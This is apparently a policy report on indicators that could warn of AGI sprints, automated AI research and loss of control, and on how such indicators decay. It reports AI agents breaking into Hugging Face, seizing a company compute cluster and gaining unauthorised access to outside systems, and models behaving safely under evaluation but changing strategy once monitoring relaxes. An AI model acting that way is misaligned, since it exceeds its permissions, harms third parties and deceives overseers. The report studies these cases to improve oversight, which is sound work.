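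Some of the public evidence in 2026 suggested that China was not in a state sprint toward AGI. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the threat from Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models. A government that had gathered its best people and chips into one secret project would be unlikely to leave so many companies competing and releasing their model weights, though it could run a smaller project alongside them.

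### Combining two signs

If those companies all stopped releasing their weights within a few weeks of each other, the cause might be a sprint or a security crackdown. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will lock down Chinese models once they match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos, the model that led the White House to start vetting frontier models.

Suppose analysts give business as usual an 80% chance, a security crackdown 15% and a sprint 5%. The table shows how two signs would change those estimates. All the starting figures are invented.

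| | Business as usual | Security crackdown | Sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that releases stop | 2% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that top researchers from several companies join one state body | 1% | 5% | 60% |
| **Estimate after releases stop** | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| **Estimate after both signs** | 1% | 16% | 84% |

If a country's AI companies stop releasing open models, a state sprint toward AGI becomes more likely, but a security crackdown remains the better explanation. If their researchers are also moved into merged teams, a sprint becomes the better explanation, because a government worried about hackers has little reason to merge its companies' research teams. A third sign, such as new limits on publishing, would help much less, because the same security order could end both releases and publications.

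### An American project

A Chinese analyst who checked the signs in the table one by one could conclude that an American sprint was under way, even while American companies were still competing fiercely. The United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme in January 2025, according to SCSP. But most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, and the leading companies publish few details of their methods. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argued that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, which is a reason for more secrecy with or without a sprint.

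*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives a better idea of what to look for. It asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether Washington should centralise AGI development. One route to centralisation would be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could claim most of the computing hardware needed for frontier training, which would in effect stop such training elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. Whether the law permits this is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

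An American sprint that followed this model would therefore leave unusually clear signs, such as federal orders diverting chips to one project and rival companies abandoning their largest training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants Congress to let an expert board block new models, which would normally require public legislation. China's government could act with much less public argument, so observers using the same list would probably detect an American project sooner than a Chinese one.

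The proposed safety features could also be informative. They include rules for pausing the project, a division that tracks adversaries' progress, and a separate project to develop ways of verifying international agreements. Rivals could not confirm that a secret project would obey its pause rules, but openly funded work on verification would be some evidence that the US government wanted to keep a deal possible.

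### Concealment and bluff

A government sprinting toward AGI would try to hide the signs if it wanted to avoid sabotage or a rival sprint. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats a covert state project with secret data centres as a separate problem from monitoring known companies, because inspectors may not know the project exists.

Concealment also makes the signs that do appear weaker evidence. If a careful government hid the movement of researchers so well that outsiders noticed it in only 10% of sprints, not 60%, seeing both signs in the example above would put the chance of a sprint at 46% instead of 84%. Seeing no movement would be almost no reassurance, since outsiders would usually see none during a well-hidden sprint either.

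Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military building site near the Chinese capital may hide an AGI data centre. Webster concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would conceal any evidence. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that a lack of evidence can never count against the theory, and this reasoning can lead analysts to see a secret project anywhere. A useful test would be to look for something that a command bunker does not need, such as several hundred megawatts of power and the equipment to remove the heat.

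A rival might also deliberately mislead observers about its progress. AI Frontiers expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes it look less advanced. Other governments might exaggerate their progress to attract talent and investment or to deter an opponent. Predd and colleagues have players learn of China's moonshot from intelligence reports, whereas in Girven's summary China announces it. Analysts should treat intelligence reports and announcements differently, because an announcement is easy to make and may be aimed at foreign audiences. Taking chips away from profitable companies is expensive, so a bluffing government is less likely to do it.

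Analysts could also miss progress by watching the wrong things. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 partly because its developers relied more on better algorithms than on enormous computing power. Watching chips, data centres and power lines would reveal little about such a breakthrough.

### How a false alarm could start a race

Levin and Maas describe a point at which AGI becomes mainly an engineering problem, so that a very large budget could bring it within a few years. A government that believes this point has come has to assume that its rivals may believe it too, and might sprint pre-emptively even if it is unsure that AGI is within reach. A rival's analysts would then see a real sprint and could conclude that their own government had to join in, so a mistaken warning could become true.

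Even a fairly reliable system would eventually make such a mistake. If each of two governments had a 5% chance of a serious false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

At 1% a year it would still be about 18%. Not every false alarm would lead to a sprint, but one might be enough.

Governments have overreacted to rivals' technology before. In 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers. DARPA spent about $100 million a year on the initiative for a decade, and Levin and Maas conclude that it had misjudged how close the goal was. The Japanese project also fell well short of its aims.

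Hannas and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet boasting encouraged the fear. Correcting a false alarm does not necessarily stop a programme that the alarm helped to start. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped cut the American estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Similarly, the Manhattan Project's scientists began work fearing a German bomb, and most carried on after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

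Sabotage would be a more dangerous response than racing. Under a proposed deterrence scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack its AI projects and so attacks first. It also notes that the espionage needed to watch a rival closely can raise tensions and look like an attempt to steal the rival's technology.

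Better information could reduce these dangers. Hannas and colleagues wanted systematic monitoring partly to protect American policy from hype about China. Barnett recommends that governments track other countries' AI progress to gauge the overall risk and to notice when a rival is approaching dangerous capabilities. He also suggests that rivals tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. A government could check the data centre locations against satellite images but would have to trust its rival about much of the rest.

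Barnett concludes that no reliable indicators will appear before it is too late to restrain AI, and that governments should therefore act early. Some early actions, such as tracking chips and preparing ways to verify an agreement, would be useful even if the rival turned out not to be sprinting. A counter-sprint would instead give that rival a reason to start. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, urge Washington to plan now for crises whose course nobody can predict. Officials can make such plans without believing that a sprint has begun, and could use them to decide in advance how much evidence they would need before starting their own.

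## Which signals are public and which need access to developers

A government building a watch list has to know which signs it can collect itself and which it would have to ask or compel a company to provide. For three of the four scenarios, many of the most useful signs are in the records of a few frontier developers. In the fourth, a foreign government sprints toward AGI. It would keep its plans secret, and no AI company could disclose them.

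### Who could collect each indicator

The table sorts the main indicators from all the sets by who can observe them. Anyone can check released models, benchmark scores, job advertisements and capital spending. States can also use satellite images, procurement records and intelligence. Developers publish some figures voluntarily, and the remaining signs require access to developers. Each indicator appears in the most open group that would give a usable reading, and an indicator that serves two scenarios counts in both. These groups do not come from the sets, so the placements are judgements.

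| Scenario | Visible to anyone | State collection | Developer's choice | Developer access only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden capability jump | 4: reasoning benchmarks; time horizons of released models; productivity and adoption figures; capital spending | 1: who is using large amounts of compute | 1: cost of training runs | 2: dangerous abilities with safeguards off; scores of unreleased models |
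| Automated AI research | 8: long tasks; messy tasks; learning on the fly; benchmarks for engineering, experiments, ideation and strategy; hiring and layoffs | 0 | 4: size of tasks handed to AI; kinds of task in research; measurements of research progress; researchers' impressions | 4: division of R&D spending; gap between internal and public models; share of research done by AI; trials with and without AI |
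| Loss of control | 5: deception, manipulation, goal misgeneralisation and drift in released models; online discussion | 1: unusual hardware purchases | 3: reported incidents; how often agents exceed their permissions; how often models suspect a test | 5: scheming, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition in internal use; staff warnings; time taken to regain control |
| State sprint | 5: researchers vanish; researchers gather in one organisation; nationalistic AI policy; directives that name AGI; open models stop appearing | 4: chips gathered under one authority; new data centres and power supply; large purchases; a budget and deadline | 1: rival companies abandon their largest training runs | 0 |
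| Total | 22 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The share of research done by AI is in the last column even though Anthropic has published a figure for it. Companies define the share differently, and an outsider would need company records to compare the companies.

Loss of control has the largest share of signs that need developer access, at 5 of 14 (36%). The share is a quarter for both a capability jump and automated research, and zero for a sprint. These shares depend on how finely each set divides its subject. For example, CSET lists four benchmarks for research tasks, and counting them as one would raise the share for automated research to 4 of 13 (31%). With that change, signs that need developer access or that developers release by choice would make up 62% of the set for automated research and 57% of the set for loss of control.

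Loss of control is the hardest scenario to detect from outside. An inspector with access to a company could find out whether it has automated its research, because the company would know. But an AI system that is escaping control may hide this from its own developer, so access would reveal only what the developer had noticed. Public signs help little because they come mostly from released models, while the emergency that Wasil and colleagues described begins with a model in internal use.

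Five of the ten signs of a state sprint are public, and intelligence agencies can observe four more. A sprint is still harder to detect than this count suggests, because most of the public signs have ordinary explanations and a government can try to hide the other four.

### Stronger models that outsiders cannot test

Public benchmarks cover only the models that companies have released. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest of these models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

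The size of the gap depends on how long a company holds a model back and how fast its models are improving:

internal time horizon ÷ public time horizon = 2^(months held back ÷ doubling time in months)

If the public model is six months behind the internal one and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the internal model could complete tasks 2.8 times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the same delay would make them 8 times as long.

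A growing delay before release can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the time horizons of a company's internal models double every four months for a year, while its wait before release grows from two months to eight. Its public releases that year would then show only six months of progress. Internal horizons would grow eightfold and public ones 2.8-fold, so an outsider would measure a doubling time of eight months and might conclude that the pace of progress had halved. A company that became more worried about its models and delayed them for longer would produce this pattern.

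Toner and colleagues noted that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research is important to its competitive advantage. The gap between a model's first use inside the company and its release is therefore itself an indicator, which they marked as easy to collect now. It would be easy for a company, which knows both dates.

Developers' own measurements already differ from independent ones. According to a 2026 plan by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI's index rose above its trend line only that autumn. Differences between the tests may explain part of the lag.

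The public also learns about incidents late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) traces how companies disclosed that summer's intrusions. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In August, OpenAI added that its agents had collaborated on planning the hack in early May.

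The first public warning came from the victim, which was unusually well placed to notice because it uses AI in its defences. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models also took over one of the company's own computing clusters. An incident confined to that cluster would have had no outside victim to report it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs after Hugging Face's disclosure and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the public heard of it, and one of the models involved was an internal research model. The Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents Level 2 on its own scale and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain, because each organisation had released a different amount of detail.

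Developers sometimes volunteer bad news early. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which outsiders could not have learned from any product on sale. A model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

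Companies' voluntary disclosures are a poor basis for regular monitoring. Toner and colleagues wrote that they are patchy because companies have little incentive to collect the data, which may be commercially sensitive, and may pick figures that support a story they want to tell investors. Sarma and colleagues added that a company may not want to publish alone while its rivals stay silent, but they still judged developers best placed to track how much of their research AI does. They thought outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be "far less reliable".

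### A signal from privileged testing

In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test result that customers could not have produced. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for testing models. Its designers gave the network strong security controls and planted no deliberate way in. Both models broke through in every completed run, without human help, by finding routes that the designers had not intended.

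Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had only just become the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network.

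Some signs can stay hidden from the public even after a company releases a model. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published the result, but AISI had tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. A customer who tried the same attack would probably run into those safeguards and learn little about what the model could do without them.

The result is strong evidence about RAND's "sensitive capabilities" but weaker evidence of a sudden jump. The simulated network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and all-or-nothing scoring can make a jump look larger than it is.

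AISI's time horizons for hacking tasks track progress in finer steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and cut it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second 5.9-fold. Newer models then surpassed the February projection. Government testing therefore showed hacking ability accelerating well before any model solved Zero Energy.

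Privileged tests can also go out of date before a release. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. The newer version did better and was the first model to complete both ranges AISI had at the time. Testing only the earlier version would have understated the model's capabilities.

AISI's access covers some signs of the other scenarios. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracked simplified versions of the skills a model needs to do AI research and to copy itself, and the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These tests don't show how a company uses its models, so AISI could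 find that a model was able to automate research without learning whether it was doing so.

### What each channel would deliver

Laws, agreements and employees could each reveal some of the signs that are now visible only inside companies. The table compares what each would reveal about the three most important.

| Channel | Abilities of unreleased models | Share of research done by AI | Internal incidents |
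|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Summaries of risk assessments | No | Only the most serious |
| EU code of practice (in use) | Little until release in the EU | No | Serious ones, but perhaps not from internal use abroad |
| Voluntary testing (in use) | Yes, if the developer offers the model | No | Only those that occur during tests |
| Auditors under the White House accord (promised) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
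| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Summaries of risk assessments | No | Critical ones, within 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Models that show they can speed up AI research | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, through evaluators inside companies | Possibly | Possibly |
| Whistleblower protection (partly in force) | Occasionally | Occasionally | Occasionally |

None of these channels is certain to supply the share of research done by AI, which is the figure that RAND's 50% trigger needs.

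SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models in internal use, but IFP found that neither law requires disclosures about automated research. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could learn from these summaries that a company was worried without learning how fast its research was going.

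SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. IFP concluded that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. The law would provide evidence of a loss of control after serious harm, but little early warning.

The EU code of practice asks the companies that sign it to assess and report on risks that include loss of control. Its main weakness as a source of indicators is its limited geographic reach. Toner and colleagues pointed out that the EU's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. If a California company runs an unreleased model on American servers to do its own research, EU regulators may hear nothing about it until the company wants to sell the model in Europe. Toner and colleagues also found that neither the code nor SB 53 revealed much about the progress of automated research.

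Voluntary testing has so far produced more hard evidence, including the Zero Energy result, than any law. The American version of this testing has a 30-day window before release, which would miss most internal use. Sarma and colleagues wanted security testers to have trusted access to frontier systems. That access would have to begin before internal deployment to catch loss of control or automated research.

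The White House accord of September 2026 could fill some of the gap. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards exist.

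Auditors could read usage records, incident logs and compute allocations, which would supply most of the non-public signs for the automated research and loss of control scenarios. But an auditor normally reports to the company that hires it. If audit standards cover only whether controls exist, the government may receive assurances about procedures but no indicators. To provide warning, the standards would need to name a few figures that auditors must check and report to the government.

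IFP describes two pending bills that cover internal use directly. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. It would also require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. These disclosures would mainly reveal signs of loss of control, much sooner than the three months it took for Anthropic's April intrusion to come out.

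The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This is the closest any bill comes to a reporting trigger for automated research. But the "unprompted" condition may defeat the purpose, because researchers prompt agents to do research every day. A company could automate most of its work this way and never have to file such a report.

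Two newer proposals would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The approval process would reveal the model's abilities but not its earlier internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could follow all the signs in the access column. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow to more than 20 times its current level by then.

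An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let the Energy Department evaluate loss-of-control incidents. Stix and colleagues listed it with SB 53 and the EU code among measures that place duties on developers. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the bill's definition covers AI that departs from established rules, works beyond its intended scope or undermines shutdown. Like the EU code's definition, it is wide enough to include minor mishaps, which is useful for collecting indications as long as nobody treats every report as an alarm.

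Whistleblowers could disclose signs that reporting forms would not cover, such as a safety team's request for a pause that was overruled. Toner and colleagues noted that most existing protections concern illegal conduct, and a company that automates its research at a reckless pace may not be breaking any law. SB 53 protects employees who report an activity they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in Congress since May 2025, would extend protection to disclosures about security flaws and dangers to public health or safety.

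Employees already speak publicly, but often without evidence that others can check. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that called for tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. IFP found no specific justification in the letter for its claims, including that companies were close to fully automating AI research. Better protection could let employees pass on the figures behind such a claim. But their warnings would still come at irregular intervals, from people who see only part of a company, so officials could not use them to measure a trend.

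### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP, a think tank, wrote its 23 recommendations for American policymakers because it thought automated research could accelerate AI with little warning. Its plan lists five kinds of information that would help outsiders follow automated research. The first three largely follow CSET's groups of indicators: broad abilities (to which the plan adds the science behind them), abilities specific to AI research, and signs inside companies. The fourth is companies' risk management and incidents, and the fifth is the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave.

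IFP wants the first three published voluntarily and the last two required by law. It reasons that most frontier developers in the United States and China already know the general technical findings, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. It also argues that the public interest in a company's use of automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity, but that some breakthroughs should stay private. Companies used to publish more. In 2020, for example, OpenAI gave details of GPT-3's design, training and data.

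The plan is weakest on the most important hidden signs, because disclosure of the share of research done by AI, the gap between models and the division of compute is all voluntary. IFP relies on employees and industry bodies to revive the old habit of openness, but developers' reluctance to publish alone, which Sarma and colleagues described, is strongest for these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish a good deal about automated research in the second half of 2026, which supports IFP's approach. But their figures measure different things, so a government cannot compare them.

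A separate IFP recommendation could partly make up for this. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside frontier developers, where they could see major research projects and internal deployments directly if the companies agreed.

American disclosure laws would not reach foreign developers, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to collect information on Chinese regulators, laboratory leaders, researchers, chip companies and the firms that run laboratories' computer systems. A joint team would use it to warn when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. The information would supply most of the sprint indicators in the state-collection column, and possibly the budget and deadline that no public source would reveal.

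To monitor compute, the plan would have agencies locate large foreign concentrations of AI chips and work out how their owners were using them, drawing on intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records. The Commerce Department would also keep a registry of AI chips, based on chipmakers' knowledge of their customers.

Barnett gives reasons to expect monitoring of AI computing power to work reasonably well today. Relatively few large data centres hold the great majority of it, and a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. This makes new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Secret military sites are harder to monitor because states may refuse inspections.

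Developers can also train models in data centres outside their own country. According to IFP, the White House said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, through cloud services. Satellite images of China would not have shown this training. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Licence applications would give officials a record that they previously lacked.

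Monitoring will also get harder as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At tenfold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need 1,000 in two years. Its power demand would fall from about 150 megawatts to 1.5, roughly that of a large office building. A state racing for the frontier would still want the biggest clusters, so its effort would be easier to detect than a small project trying to match older models. Once a model exists, a few chips can run it, and outsiders would be unlikely to detect that.

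IFP also wants investment in methods to verify how data centres use their chips. Metered power draw could indicate whether a site was training a model or serving customers, without exposing any data. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to check a company's account of it. Such tools could let others measure how a company allocates its compute instead of relying on its claims, but they are immature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them.

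### Would mandatory reports end informal sharing?

Some participants in CSET's workshop had worked in government and praised frontier developers' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues explained that a legal duty to disclose could reduce this sharing, because a company facing strict requirements might give its lawyers more say over what staff could tell officials. Laws also change slowly, so a statute from 2025 might have required scores on benchmarks that no longer matter and left companies with less reason to mention the ones that do.

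This is a serious objection to long lists of compulsory indicators. An official may learn more by phoning a researcher to ask why an experiment surprised everyone than by reading a quarterly form. Toner and colleagues proposed softer methods that preserve such conversations, including informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. They also suggested two tiers, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. A company's lawyers would worry less about a confidential report than about one its rivals could read.

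A short list of reporting requirements would also limit the harm. IFP would require disclosure mainly about incidents and risk management, which officials need to know about even when a company would rather not tell them. If every developer had to report, none would suffer for being the only one to admit a problem. Officials could keep asking informally about everything else, and lawmakers could let an agency update the technical definitions without a new statute.

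The evidence from 2026 is mixed. SB 53 has applied since January, and companies published more about automated research that year than before, so the law did not visibly discourage them from publishing. But it did not cover the figures they published, and outsiders cannot see whether private conversations became more guarded. OpenAI also shared details of the Hugging Face intrusion though no state law required it to, which supports relying on voluntary disclosure. But Hugging Face had already told the public that an AI agent had broken in, and the victim of the next intrusion may never notice it.

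## How the sets would be kept up to date, and by whom

Even a list that officials can fill with data goes out of date unless somebody revises it. Most of the sets have appeared only once, and only two of the organizations that produced them seem to have published a real update.

### What each set provides for its own upkeep

Toner and colleagues called their 14 indicators an "incomplete, initial list", drawn from a longer one that the workshop had generated and ranked. As next steps, they suggested systematically gathering the indicators that are easy to collect, developing better benchmarks and finding ways to collect the most valuable data. They set no date for a second edition and assigned nobody to produce it. In August 2026, CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* still directed readers to the January report.

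Other groups have continued the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that benchmark scores may not reflect how much of their research companies actually automate. Its proposed metrics include how researchers divide their time, capital's share of research spending, and incidents in which AI subverts oversight. They are meant to help show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, which CSET's list barely covers. Khan, who worked on the CSET report, also helped write the Institute for Progress plan, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

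The Institute for Security and Technology kept monitoring, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had said it would, and applied its own scale to the summer's intrusions. It found signs of five of its seven indicators, including deception and scheming, and chose Level 2. Five indicators in a single case could have meant Level 4, so Level 2 makes sense only if the five were spread over separate incidents or the analysts read the criteria strictly. The scale still needs a rule for combining its criteria. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

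RAND called for much faster tracking than anyone does now. If transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, Sarma and colleagues wrote, "annual assessments will be too slow". They compared the monitoring they wanted to quantitative finance, where statistical models take in many fast-moving signals and analysts adjust the results. They also proposed dashboards that would combine the compute and cost trends Epoch AI already publishes with AI's share of research tasks and companies' own risk evaluations. But they set no date for reviewing their own table.

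Yearly updates are already demanding for a large group of experts. The second International AI Safety Report, with contributions from 100 experts, appeared a year after the first, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Britain's scenarios have been updated more slowly. The government wrote the first set in 2023, published a version in April 2025, and replaced it on 15 June 2026. The Government Office for Science calls the 2026 report an update of the 2025 one but gives no date for the next. About 17 months passed between the 2023 summit and the first publication. At the seven-month doubling time that RAND cites for that period, the length of tasks models could complete grew about fivefold.

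The remaining sets have weaker provisions for updating, or none. The Canadian workshop report and the Centre for Future Generations named nobody to follow events. Cremer and Whittlestone expected their map to need revision but republished it with the same canaries. The software that Hannas and colleagues designed would keep finding new evidence, but analysts would still have to notice when a keyword had stopped being useful.

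### Why indicators decay

People who are judged by a measure try to raise it, which makes it less reliable. Sarma and colleagues see this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in AI benchmarks.

The most visible form of decay is saturation. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult. When it appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have clustered in the high 80s. A government that relied on MMLU after 2023 would have seen almost none of the rapid progress that followed.

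Test questions also leak into training data. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly supplied it 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions before. The effect on a score is easy to work out if a model answers every leaked question correctly:

observed score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × score on new questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of new questions and all leaked ones. If 30% of the test has leaked, it scores 72%. A successor with the same ability, trained after half the test has leaked, scores 80%. An official would see an eight-point gain even though ability had not improved.

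Developers can inflate a score without any leak. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it in LM Arena, a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the model Meta released. Developers also often report results obtained with unusual prompts, and outside testers often get much lower scores.

The last problem is that models recognise tests. Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists this as a growing obstacle to safety testing before release. In experiments by Palisade Research, described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, some models complied during explicit evaluation and changed strategy once monitoring seemed to relax. For a warning list, test recognition tends to cause missed warnings because it makes behaviour look safer than it is, whereas leaked questions tend to cause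 false alarms because they exaggerate ability.

### RAND's remedies

Sarma and colleagues recommend held-out tests, whose questions an independent body keeps secret under strict access rules. They also favour benchmarks that add new questions every month and software that generates questions at test time. LiveCodeBench, for example, uses recent problems from programming competitions, which a model cannot have memorised if its training ended before the contest.

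In the example above, both models would score 60% on a held-out test. Comparing that with the public score would also show the size of the leak: (80 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 50%.

Whether test questions stay secret depends on the body that holds them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Sarma and colleagues still consider FrontierMath's design promising, which is reasonable because the fault lay in how funding and access were arranged and disclosed.

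Monthly questions create a different problem, because a new batch may be easier than the last. Test designers can correct for this by repeating some secret questions in each batch and comparing results on those. Neither new nor secret questions stop a model from recognising a test, because they still look like test questions. For that reason, the Institute for Security and Technology's working group wanted continuous monitoring after release, including persistent telemetry (automatic records of what a system does).

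RAND's other remedy is to read several imperfect signals together, which works only if they fail for different reasons. Three public coding benchmarks could all leak into the same training run, but a held-out test, researchers' own impressions and the size of the tasks staff hand to AI are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at once.

### RAND's status column after ten months

The "current status" column of RAND's table, which dates from about February 2026, shows how quickly such entries expire.

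| Domain | Entry in February 2026 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | The second half no longer holds |
| R&D automation | Large reported productivity gains; people still direct strategy and form new hypotheses | Too weak on productivity; still true of strategy, only partly of hypotheses |
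| Economic utility | Some workers are more productive; no effect visible in national statistics | Not shown to have changed |
| Compute investment | Frontier training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Upper figure probably too low |
| Sensitive capabilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | No longer holds for hacking |

The claim about ARC-AGI-2 was doubtful from the start, given the score recorded elsewhere in the same report. The claim about FrontierMath now looks doubtful too, since AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

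Hacking changed fastest. On 23 June, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported a warning from an international alliance of intelligence agencies that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. About three weeks later, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion that it and OpenAI traced to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) noted that researchers had turned off the safety guardrails for that test, so the episode showed what the models could do more than what customers could do with them. By December, AI had defeated AISI's hardest simulated network. None of this settles the biological part of the entry, and a revised table should give hacking, biology and autonomous operation a row each.

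The phrase "productivity gains" understates how far R&D automation has gone at Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of the research work by August. OpenAI's researchers credited an AI agent with helping to produce key insights behind their newest model, although people still set the priorities.

The other two verdicts are less certain. Global AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 2.1-fold over ten months. If the largest training runs had grown at the same rate, the most expensive would now cost over $2 billion. But companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers, and only developers know what their runs cost. The economic entry needs a new check against national statistics, which lag behind events, before anyone renews it.

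At least two of the five entries therefore contained a false statement within ten months, which bears out RAND's doubts about annual assessment.

### A refresh procedure

The procedure below combines elements mostly taken from the sources above. None of those sources proposes the whole procedure, and the numerical rules are illustrations.

A full review on a fixed date each quarter is a reasonable compromise, with an extra one whenever a trigger fires. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Each entry should give the date of its evidence so that readers can see which ones are stale.

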